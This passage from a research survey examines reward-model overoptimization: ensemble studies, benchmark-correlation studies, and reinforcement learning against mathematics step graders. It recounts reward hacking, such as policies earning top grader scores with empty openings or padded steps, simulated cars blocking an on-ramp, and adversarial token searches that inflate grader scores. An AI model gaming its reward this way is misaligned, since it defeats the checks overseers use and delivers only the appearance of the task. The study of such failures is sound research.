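Gao and colleagues found some evidence, which they call weak, that reward models that do equally well on held-out comparisons are equally safe to optimize against. Proxies with similar held-out loss reached similar gold scores under best-of-1,000, whether they achieved that loss through model size or through the amount of training data. Most of the data points are averages over several training runs, which can hide differences between individual models.

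In an earlier experiment with human preferences, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in two and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model to train a policy and the other to measure the result. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the policy's scores rose under both models but diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) notes that Bai and colleagues also found their reward model to be less accurate on pairs of answers that it scored highly, the kind that optimization favours.

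Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that the gap understated the problem, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a language model learns from general text. To test their suspicion, they pretrained a model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which produced 25 reward models per task and size.

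The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy at judging summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. They also disagreed more than half the time when picking the best answer from a chat assistant.

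Each model also scored its own picks higher than the other models did. Models that shared its pretraining gave scores more similar to its own, so they overrated its picks too, while models with different pretraining scored them significantly lower. This gap persisted in larger models. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

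These results are compatible with the weak evidence from the gold-model experiment. Held-out loss may roughly predict the average quality of the selected answers without predicting which bad answers a particular reward model will select.

### What ensembles prevent

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should remove some of the errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five proxy reward models. The proxies in each ensemble differed only in the starting values of their scoring layer and the order of their training data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

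The experiments compared three ways of combining the proxies' scores. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalizes answers whose scores vary more across proxies. The mean offers less protection than the other two because one proxy with a very high score can pull it up.

Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, selecting by the ensemble's lowest score or with a variance penalty did not lead to overoptimization, but selecting by the mean score did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a KL penalty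 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with real human preferences. They judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model had a win rate of 85.3% against the initial policy. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained differently. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell even as the training objective improved. This happened most often with single models and least often with the differently pretrained ensembles.

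Some failures persisted even with those ensembles. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were in list format. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so a check of that data would have shown no preference for them. Summarizers trained for quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

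Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for cases close to the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that fits the biased average reward, since averaging removes only the independent part of the error.

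### Training a new policy on a frozen reward model

In robotics and games, developers often train the reward model alongside the policy, updating it after each round of comparisons between the policy's latest trajectories. If the policy ends up behaving well, the reward model seems to have worked. McKinney and colleagues tested this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new, randomly initialized policy on it. Their true reward was the simulator's reward function.

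One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for totals of 1 million to 8 million steps. Original policies that trained longer ran better, but new policies trained on the reward models from those longer runs did worse.

A possible explanation is that a well-trained policy supplies mostly good trajectories for comparison, so the reward model learns little about poor and mediocre running. A new policy starts with random behaviour and needs scores that guide it from there. If this explanation is right, trajectories from an untrained policy are useful test cases here, and a test on the original policy's trajectories would miss the problem.

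The second task had two connected rooms and rewarded the agent for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely entered the outer room, and some reward models scored parts of it higher than anywhere in the inner room. Of the new policies trained on single reward models, some did much better than the original policy, and almost as many did much worse, with close to zero true reward. When the researchers used the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about equally well with one reward model or five, so their performance did not reveal this difference.

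Ibarz and colleagues ran a similar test in 2018, in which they froze reward models learned for Atari games and trained new policies on the frozen models. McKinney and colleagues cite the test as evidence that these failures also occur in more complex tasks, though the failures there may have different causes.

A later study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), had better results. It started from flawed reward functions written by people. One rewarded a high average speed in motorway traffic, and the self-driving cars trained on it blocked an on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't merge. The researchers repeatedly trained a policy on the current reward, compared its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and learned a correction. The comparisons therefore always included behaviour that optimization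 had just found.

New policies trained on the repaired rewards with different random seeds came close to the best achievable performance in traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. Training for longer than during the repair did no harm in the traffic task and improved the pandemic policy, but eventually worsened patients' simulated outcomes in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. Their comparisons included the failures that appeared within that many steps, and longer training may have led to others. These results come from three runs per task and may partly depend on the hand-written rewards, which already scored most behaviour sensibly.

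### Measurements on newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeated the gold-model design with current language models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They also supplied a formula for the effect of data, which the 2022 experiment had lacked. In a simplified model where true rewards are independent and normally distributed, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most

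$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL distance, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards and $p$ the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is below $\log(1 + 2pM)$, the bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, like the early part of the older curves. Beyond that point, further optimization cannot raise the bound.

The measured peak in gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, though plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well at 0.990. If the peak gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, squaring the number of comparisons $M$ raises it by only 41%, so extra robustness requires far more data. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers by the formula for the optimized policy. They did not train a policy, so they did not test the reinforcement learning curve.

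In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and picked the better one, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. They trained the policies on these verdicts with online direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred story in each new pair more likely and the other less likely. They tracked quality with Elo ratings, a system from chess, based on verdicts from a 32-billion-parameter gold model.

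At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on held-out stories more often than the direct judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating. After the peak, policies trained with reasoning judges lost 130 points on average, while those trained with direct judges lost 60. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

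In one pair of runs, the judge with higher held-out accuracy produced the worse final policy. Training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its held-out accuracy from about 60% to 83%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at 803 points, and a comparison at that point would have favored the trained judge. By step 460, the policy's score had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy that learned from the untrained judge.

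The gold score thus still rises and then falls with newer models, although several of the best runs were still close to their peaks when the measurements ended. Larger proxies still help. Policy size made more difference than in 2022. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. This need not contradict the older result, which measured KL distance instead of training steps. Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed KL records and did not fit a curve to them, so it is still unknown whether the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning holds for these models.

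### Errors that the gold score misses

A gold model is also a learned reward model, and it can make mistakes on unfamiliar outputs. The gold model in the writing experiment agreed with the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but that figure doesn't measure how well it judges stories from an optimized policy. In one of the winning runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of judge, those from the direct judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm their advantage in gold ratings.

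In the ensemble experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with a general language model that had not seen the preference data. They measured more overoptimization with it than with the larger reward model. An evaluator trained on the same data as the proxies can share their mistakes, which makes the measured gap too small.

Even a perfect copy of human judgement would miss cases where the judges are wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a 2017 example from Christiano and colleagues, in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on those judgements would have given the hand a high score too.

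A falling gold score doesn't show what kind of failure occurred either. The same drop in the average could mean that every answer is slightly worse or that one in ten is useless, and a test designer would need different examples for each case. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists, the copied passages and the missing numbers by examining the outputs.

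## Studies of whether benchmark scores predict optimized behaviour

Gold-model experiments follow a few reward models closely through optimization. Other researchers test more reward models on a static benchmark, optimize a policy against each, and check whether the reward models with the best scores produced the best policies. If they did, developers could choose a reward model by its benchmark score and skip the expensive training runs. These studies measure a policy's average quality, so even if the correlation were perfect, developers could not use it to predict which failures a policy will learn.

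These studies use two measures of correlation. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The $r^2$ of two quantities is the share of the variation in one that can be explained by a straight-line relationship with the other.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. The static test was RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, with 2,733 distinct prompts. A proxy's accuracy was the share of answer pairs on which it agreed with the gold model.

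They measured the outcome as the gain in gold score from optimizing against the proxy, divided by the gain from optimizing against the gold model itself:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score. The ratio is 1 if optimizing the proxy raised $J$ as much as optimizing the gold reward did, and negative if it lowered $J$.

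Accuracy had a Spearman correlation with this ratio of 0.75 under best-of-1,280 and 0.61 under PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) without a KL penalty. The most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy. The mean reciprocal rank of its policy, which would be 1 if it always came first and 0.5 if it always came second, was 0.63 under best-of-n and 0.52 under PPO.

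Proxies of similar accuracy also led to quite different results. This would not happen if a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, an accuracy of $a$ would fix the share of each point of proxy score that carries over to the gold score. Wen and colleagues calculated the relation numerically, but it has a simple form:

$$\cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

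The share would be 0.50 at 75% accuracy and 0.90 at 90%. Some measured values were far from this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy as optimization continued, while with another it fell for almost all of them, including proxies of similar accuracy.

The quality of the test answers affected the correlation. The researchers sorted many answers to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Pairs of a middling and a poor answer were the most predictive for best-of-n, while pairs of a top and a middling answer were the most predictive for PPO, probably because PPO pushed the policy to higher gold scores. This suggests that scrambled answers, which mostly belong near the bottom of the ranking, would predict PPO results poorly.

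PPO results were also harder to predict than best-of-n results for individual subjects. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on those prompts, but only at 0.15 with PPO results. Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, whereas PPO updates one set of parameters for all prompts, so training on one subject can affect another.

A moderate KL penalty made PPO's results more predictable. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05, although the policy trained on the most accurate proxy ranked lower on average. The same reward models gave a correlation of 0.61 without a penalty in the main experiment, so differences of about 0.1 may be noise.

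Reward models that differ only in label noise are probably easier to rank than those developers choose between, which also differ in size, data and training method. Wen and colleagues tested public reward models under best-of-32 sampling. Models with higher RewardBench accuracy still tended to select better answers, but models with similar accuracy again selected answers of varying quality.

### Sixteen tests of fourteen public reward models

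Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared different tests on the same 14 public reward models, including five process reward models, using 500 mathematics problems with known answers. The same group's earlier benchmark, RewardMATH, had already suggested that test design was important. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) reported that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimization, while scores on the mathematics part of RewardBench showed almost no correlation.

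For each reward model, Kim and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 answers per problem. They fitted one curve to the true reward of the selected answers and another to the reward model's own scores, using the best-of-n formula from the gold-model experiment. The *degree of overoptimization* is the area between the two curves, divided by the area under the true one:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

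Here $x$ is the square root of the KL distance, $k$ is its largest value, $f$ is the true curve and $g$ is the reward model's curve. When $\gamma$ is zero, the curves coincide. The name is slightly misleading, because $\gamma$ measures any gap between the curves, not only a decline in true reward. If the reward model's curve were always twice as high as the true one, $\gamma$ would be 1 even if the policy never got worse.

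With a policy called MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.42 for the best reward model to 0.99 for the worst. Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 evaluations per reward model, so the researchers looked for a static test that would predict it but needed less computation. The table shows eight of their 16 designs. The last column is calculated from the individual scores they list for the ten reward models they also used in PPO.

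| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Condition for credit | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ | $r^2$ with accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by a human | 1 from GPT-4 without preference training | Correct scores higher | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from GPT-4 without preference training | Correct scores higher | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a random model | Correct scores higher | 0.82 | 0.73 |
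| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 restyled versions of one answer | Correct beats all three | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 from random models | Correct beats all three | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from random models | Correct beats all nine | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | Every correct beats every wrong | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | Share of the nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.83 |

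"Random" here means that the researchers picked the source of the answers at random from about a dozen language models. The answers are real attempts that were wrong, with no noise added, so they are natural failures of other policies. The high correlations are therefore not evidence for tests made from random failures.

The first design is the mathematics part of RewardBench, which has almost no relation to $\gamma$. Its human-written solutions average 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model can do well by preferring short answers. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 95% on this test, but 20% after GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the grader that Tiwari and colleagues attacked, scored 66% on the original test. Yet in best-of-64 selection it picked a correct answer for 53% of the problems, compared with 26%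 for the OpenAssistant model.

Three restyled versions of one wrong answer gave an $r^2$ of 0.21, while three wrong answers from different models gave 0.92. As in RM-Bench, the restyled versions were concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Perturbation usually produces test cases in the same way. The three restyled versions contain essentially the same mistake, so a reward model that misses it in one will probably miss it in all three. A measure of variety based on text embeddings was almost five times as high for the wrong answers from different models.

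Variety is probably only part of the explanation. Even a single wrong answer from one other model gave an $r^2$ between 0.50 and 0.75, depending on the model, well above the figure for the three restyled answers. GPT-4o wrote the restyled answers, and Kim and colleagues describe the incorrect ones as artificial and wordy. The kind of mistake may have mattered as much as the number of different mistakes. Differences in length between the styles were not the main problem, because comparing only answers in the same style still gave an $r^2$ of 0.34.

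With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, the same contrast was 0.07 against 0.74, and the best design reached 0.84. All these figures come from the same 500 problems used to measure $\gamma$, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a developer with new prompts. The approach also worked for code. In a test with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, three-against-three comparisons predicted results on a different set of problems better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. For safety, the rank correlation exceeded 0.6, but the $r^2$ was not significant.

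### The best match to overoptimization is not the best predictor of training

The last two rows of the table use the same answers and differ only in scoring. The strict version credits a problem only if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. It predicts $\gamma$ better ($r^2$ of 0.94 against 0.89) but accuracy after PPO worse (0.74 against 0.83). Kim and colleagues therefore warn against designing a benchmark to match $\gamma$ as closely as possible, because $\gamma$ reflects one particular optimization method.

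The strict version resembles best-of-n with a large $n$, where a single high-scoring wrong answer spoils the result. PPO with a KL penalty, as in this experiment, may depend more on how the reward model scores typical answers, because weak optimization follows each class's average score. The researchers similarly suggest that PPO needs a stable signal more than a precise ranking.

However, the evidence for the difference is thin. It comes from ten reward models, and the policies trained against them with PPO solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the problems. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about two points, although testing all the policies on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The reward models differed much more under best-of-64, with accuracies from 26% to 56%.

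A reward model can also do well in such a study and still have a serious weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B produced the best PPO policy of the ten, but in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, a policy trained against it ended up writing an empty opening sentence. The two experiments combined its step scores differently, and a correlation across reward models does not show that such a change might expose a new failure.

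### Shared origins of reward model and policy

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results from both kinds of optimization on a larger scale. They tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, code and factual questions. The models' average benchmark scores correlated with their average results at 0.87 (Pearson's coefficient, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line).

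The benchmark's factual accuracy section had the highest correlation. Some of its wrong answers are natural errors, and others come from models the researchers told to insert subtle mistakes. Reward models missed the natural errors more often. The section with off-topic answers was less predictive, but none of the seven sets of tasks directly tests whether an answer stays on topic.

The researchers used 17 reward models to train a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Its average score on nine sets of tasks was 54.1 before PPO. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below cover different tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

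| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and training prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same family, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

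The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but when used to train the Tulu policy, they did worse than all nine reward models in the first row. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points. On the older RewardBench, all five mismatched reward models outscored every matched one but produced worse policies.

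Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results, calculated from the listed scores, is 0.72. Excluding the three models trained on flipped preferences changes it to −0.72. The benchmark can thus identify a very bad reward model, but among the decent ones it gave higher scores to those that didn't suit the policy. Among the nine matched reward models, the correlation is a weak −0.26 because all nine led to almost the same result.

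The reason for the mismatch effect is unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, but they did not show that this tendency affects training. They confirmed the effect with a second KL penalty setting, but the evidence comes from one policy and five mismatched reward models, three of which share a base model.

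They also reported only the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, so the table doesn't show any later decline. Two reward models with equal results could behave differently if training continued.

### Two reports of strong correlation

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests language models that judge the individual steps of an agent in tasks such as navigating a website or planning a trip. Men, Jin and colleagues drew 1,136 pairs of a right and a wrong step from the answers of ten models and checked them by hand. They report a strong relation between benchmark scores and performance when the judge guides an agent's search.

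In guided search, the judge scores possible steps, and the agent backtracks from those with low scores. The policy doesn't change, so guided search is closer to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning. A high correlation therefore fits the pattern in the other studies, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if someone trained the agent on the judge's scores.

The benchmark's average also hides a large weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right step in 80% of the pairs on planning for web tasks, but in only 15% of the pairs with deceptive pop-ups on web pages, where guessing would have given 50%. An agent that optimizes against such a judge could learn to follow the pop-ups.

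*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Each question comes with a list of points that matter to the person who asked it. A language model wrote one answer that covers these points and another that deliberately avoids them. The researchers conclude that accuracy on the benchmark reliably predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

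Their figures do not support such a strong conclusion. They compared six reward models, and the Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Two older benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14, but differences this small mean little with so few models.

The study's high figures, 0.92 and 0.93, are for a different measure, NDCG, which gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking. With six reward models and the formula used here, a random order scores 0.70 on average, and any order that puts the best model first scores at least 0.90. The benchmark did put the best model first, which would happen by chance one time in six. Each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand examples, which makes each model's score precise but still leaves only six models to rank. Ma and colleagues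 cite this number of examples as the reason their rankings are reliable.

The optimization was strong because they trained a small policy of 0.5 billion parameters with no KL penalty. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, 54%, produced the second-best policy, whose average score rose from 0.14 before training to 0.33. Another reward model, with an accuracy of 66%, produced the worst policy, whose score fell from 0.14 to 0.08, a decline that the benchmark did not predict.

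### Whether the test answers must come from the policy

In theory, a test should reflect the answers that the policy actually gives, because optimization multiplies their initial probabilities. Wen and colleagues tested this by building separate test sets from the answers of four language models, one of which was the policy they later optimized:

| Source of test answers | Correlation, best-of-n | Correlation, PPO |
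|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (Llama-3-8B) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Original RewardBench answers (several models) | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The policy's own answers gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n. The correlations typically varied by about 0.04 between repeated samples of test answers. Several of the differences are about that size, but under PPO the gap between the policy's own answers and those of Vicuna-7B is 0.12. Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the policy may not be necessary. Kim and colleagues' results agree with this, since the best designs predicted $\gamma$ well for both of their policies even though neither policy was among the models that supplied the test answers.

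The importance of shared origins in the RewardBench 2 experiments only appears to contradict this, because those experiments varied the origin of the reward model while keeping the test answers the same. A reward model may handle a broad mix of answers well and still be a poor guide for one particular policy. Malik and colleagues did not check whether a test on the Tulu policy's own answers would have exposed the mismatched reward models.

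It is also easier for a test to rank reward models than to predict their failures. If reward models that catch one policy's arithmetic mistakes usually catch another's, a test can rank them roughly correctly using answers from other policies. A mistake that only one policy makes has little effect on the ranking, but training may make that mistake more common.

For their test, Wen and colleagues took the policy's "own" answers from the initial policy, before any optimization. They found that top-ranked answers are the most informative for PPO, which suggests that answers from later in training might be more predictive. None of these five studies included answers from an optimized policy in its static test.

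## Perturbation, attack and training compared on graders of reasoning

Benchmark studies compare the average results of many reward models. To learn whether a test predicts a particular failure, researchers must run the test and the training on the same reward model. Tiwari and colleagues did this with graders of mathematical reasoning. They applied fixed perturbations, used gradients to search for text that raises the score, and ran reinforcement learning against the grader.

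The researchers used three open graders, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. The perturbation test covered Qwen and the larger Skywork grader, the search covered all three, and the training runs covered Qwen and the smaller Skywork grader, so only Qwen went through every test. The researchers took Qwen's lowest step score as its score for the whole solution. For Skywork they took the last step score, because Skywork estimates the chance of eventual success at each step.

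### Eight perturbations

For the static test, the language model GPT-4o altered solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four of the changes leave the mathematics intact, so the score should stay the same. The other four make the solution wrong or unrelated to the question.

| Change | Should the score fall? | Mean change, Qwen 7B | Mean change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
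| More words | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Different question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Harmless changes moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. The graders caught harmful changes unevenly. When GPT-4o added a false assumption, many of Qwen's scores fell by a full point, but many others hardly moved. The researchers reviewed by hand only the cases in which the score moved by more than 0.5, so some of the false assumptions that hardly moved it may have done no real damage.

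In the averages Tiwari and colleagues report, Qwen's score fell further than Skywork's when the question was different. This doesn't support their description of the two graders as having opposite weaknesses, with Skywork reliably catching mismatched questions and Qwen missing them.

A 2025 version of the study included only the perturbation test. In it, Tiwari and colleagues concluded that such graders are generally robust to superficial edits but can overlook logical errors in fluent solutions. A developer who read that version would have watched for fluent solutions with bad logic. Training against Skywork produced such solutions, but training against Qwen produced something else.

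### The search that failed against Qwen

The researchers optimized up to 100 extra tokens to raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They then added the same tokens to eight solutions from the 2025 competition. With 100 tokens, the smaller Skywork grader's average on the new solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork grader's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

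Qwen's average also fell on the eight solutions used in the search, from 0.66 to 0.44. A search that ends below its starting point hasn't found the best available text, so it is weak evidence that no effective text exists. Eight solutions is also a very small sample, and Qwen's average before any tokens were added was 0.66 on these eight but 0.29 on the other set.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to the use of the lowest step score, because optimizing one step's score lowers the others. The search could also only insert text before a solution that still contained its mistake, so it had to make the grader accept that mistake. A policy in training has the easier option of leaving out the whole solution, including the mistake.

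### What training found

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and the training problems came from the 2024 AIME. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

The policy trained against the Qwen grader reached a score of 1.0 within the first 100 steps, and its accuracy fell to zero as it settled on the opening sentence that contains no mathematics. The policy trained against the smaller Skywork grader wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. Its score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. The paper's abstract reports scores above 0.9, but its detailed results confirm this only for Qwen.

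To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers had the trained policy answer problems from the 2025 competition, then reworded its answers without changing the mathematics. The initial policy averaged 0.246, the trained policy 0.641 and the reworded answers 0.472. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% came from whatever else the grader rewarded that survived the rewording. This was not necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems barely moved.

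Rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by about 0.02 points in the static test, but it lowered the scores of optimized solutions by 0.17. The two figures come from Skywork models of different sizes, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a likely explanation is that a test on ordinary solutions averages over wordings that nobody selected for their scores, whereas training selects the few that the grader overrates.

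The low accuracy is weaker evidence against the graders than it seems. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so 3 to 4% is about one problem. A model this small solves almost none of them before training, and even a perfect grader can't reinforce correct answers that the policy never writes. The rise in scores is more informative because it shows that wrong or empty answers could earn high scores.

### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

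An earlier experiment with larger policies and more problems ended in a similar failure. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) first trained their own step grader. Its F1 score, which combines accuracy on correct and flawed solutions, averaged 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the benchmark's previous best. They then used the grader to train policies with up to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 problems.

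Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. With this rule, training of the policy Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

Suppose a solution begins with two steps of general thinking that score 0.9 and 0.8, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.6. Leaving aside the comparison with other answers, the three steps get these credits:

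| Step | Score | Credit when scores are added | Credit when the lowest counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thought | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Second thought | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Adding the scores encourages the thinking and discourages the calculation, so the policy learns to think without solving anything, as Cheng and colleagues observed. Crediting every step up to the worst one with the lowest score instead discourages the whole flawed solution, much as checking the final answer would.

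Training on the lowest score stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version of the policy averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for one trained on checked answers. At step 270, however, the policy began producing irrelevant or empty replies, and the grader's scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the grader alone.

The example suggests why. If the policy stops after its second thought, the lowest score rises from −0.6 to 0.8, so the policy still gains by leaving out the hard part. The grader also scores each step without access to later ones, so a harmless opening gets the same score whether or not a solution follows. Taking the lowest score therefore delays exploitation but still rewards writing almost nothing.

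Using checked answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. But in a run that doubled the weight of the grader's scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five steps. The step grader could have penalized the repetition, but its training data contained no examples of it.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar split. Training against a grader that had learned from step labels led to empty or nonsensical answers, while training against one that had learned without them failed much later, when the policy began to write a single step and stop. Near-empty answers are therefore not limited to the small policy and few problems that Tiwari and colleagues used.

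Some step graders have worked well in training. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained graders that write a verdict on each step and then one on the whole solution. One of these graders also explained each verdict. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with only its overall verdict as the reward averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers. A version without explanations did better on ProcessBench, with an F1 score of 67.5 against 65.7, but the policy trained with it averaged only 44.1%. When Rahman and colleagues added the share of steps judged correct to the reward, the policy padded its solutions with more steps.

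### Structured changes and random filler

Padding pays when the grader's step scores are averaged. If $m$ added steps with mean score $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$ join $k$ original steps with mean score $\bar r$, the average changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r\right)$$

For example, three steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 average 0.6. Adding three restatements that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.75, although the second step is still wrong. The lowest score stays at 0.2, provided the restatements don't change the original steps' scores.

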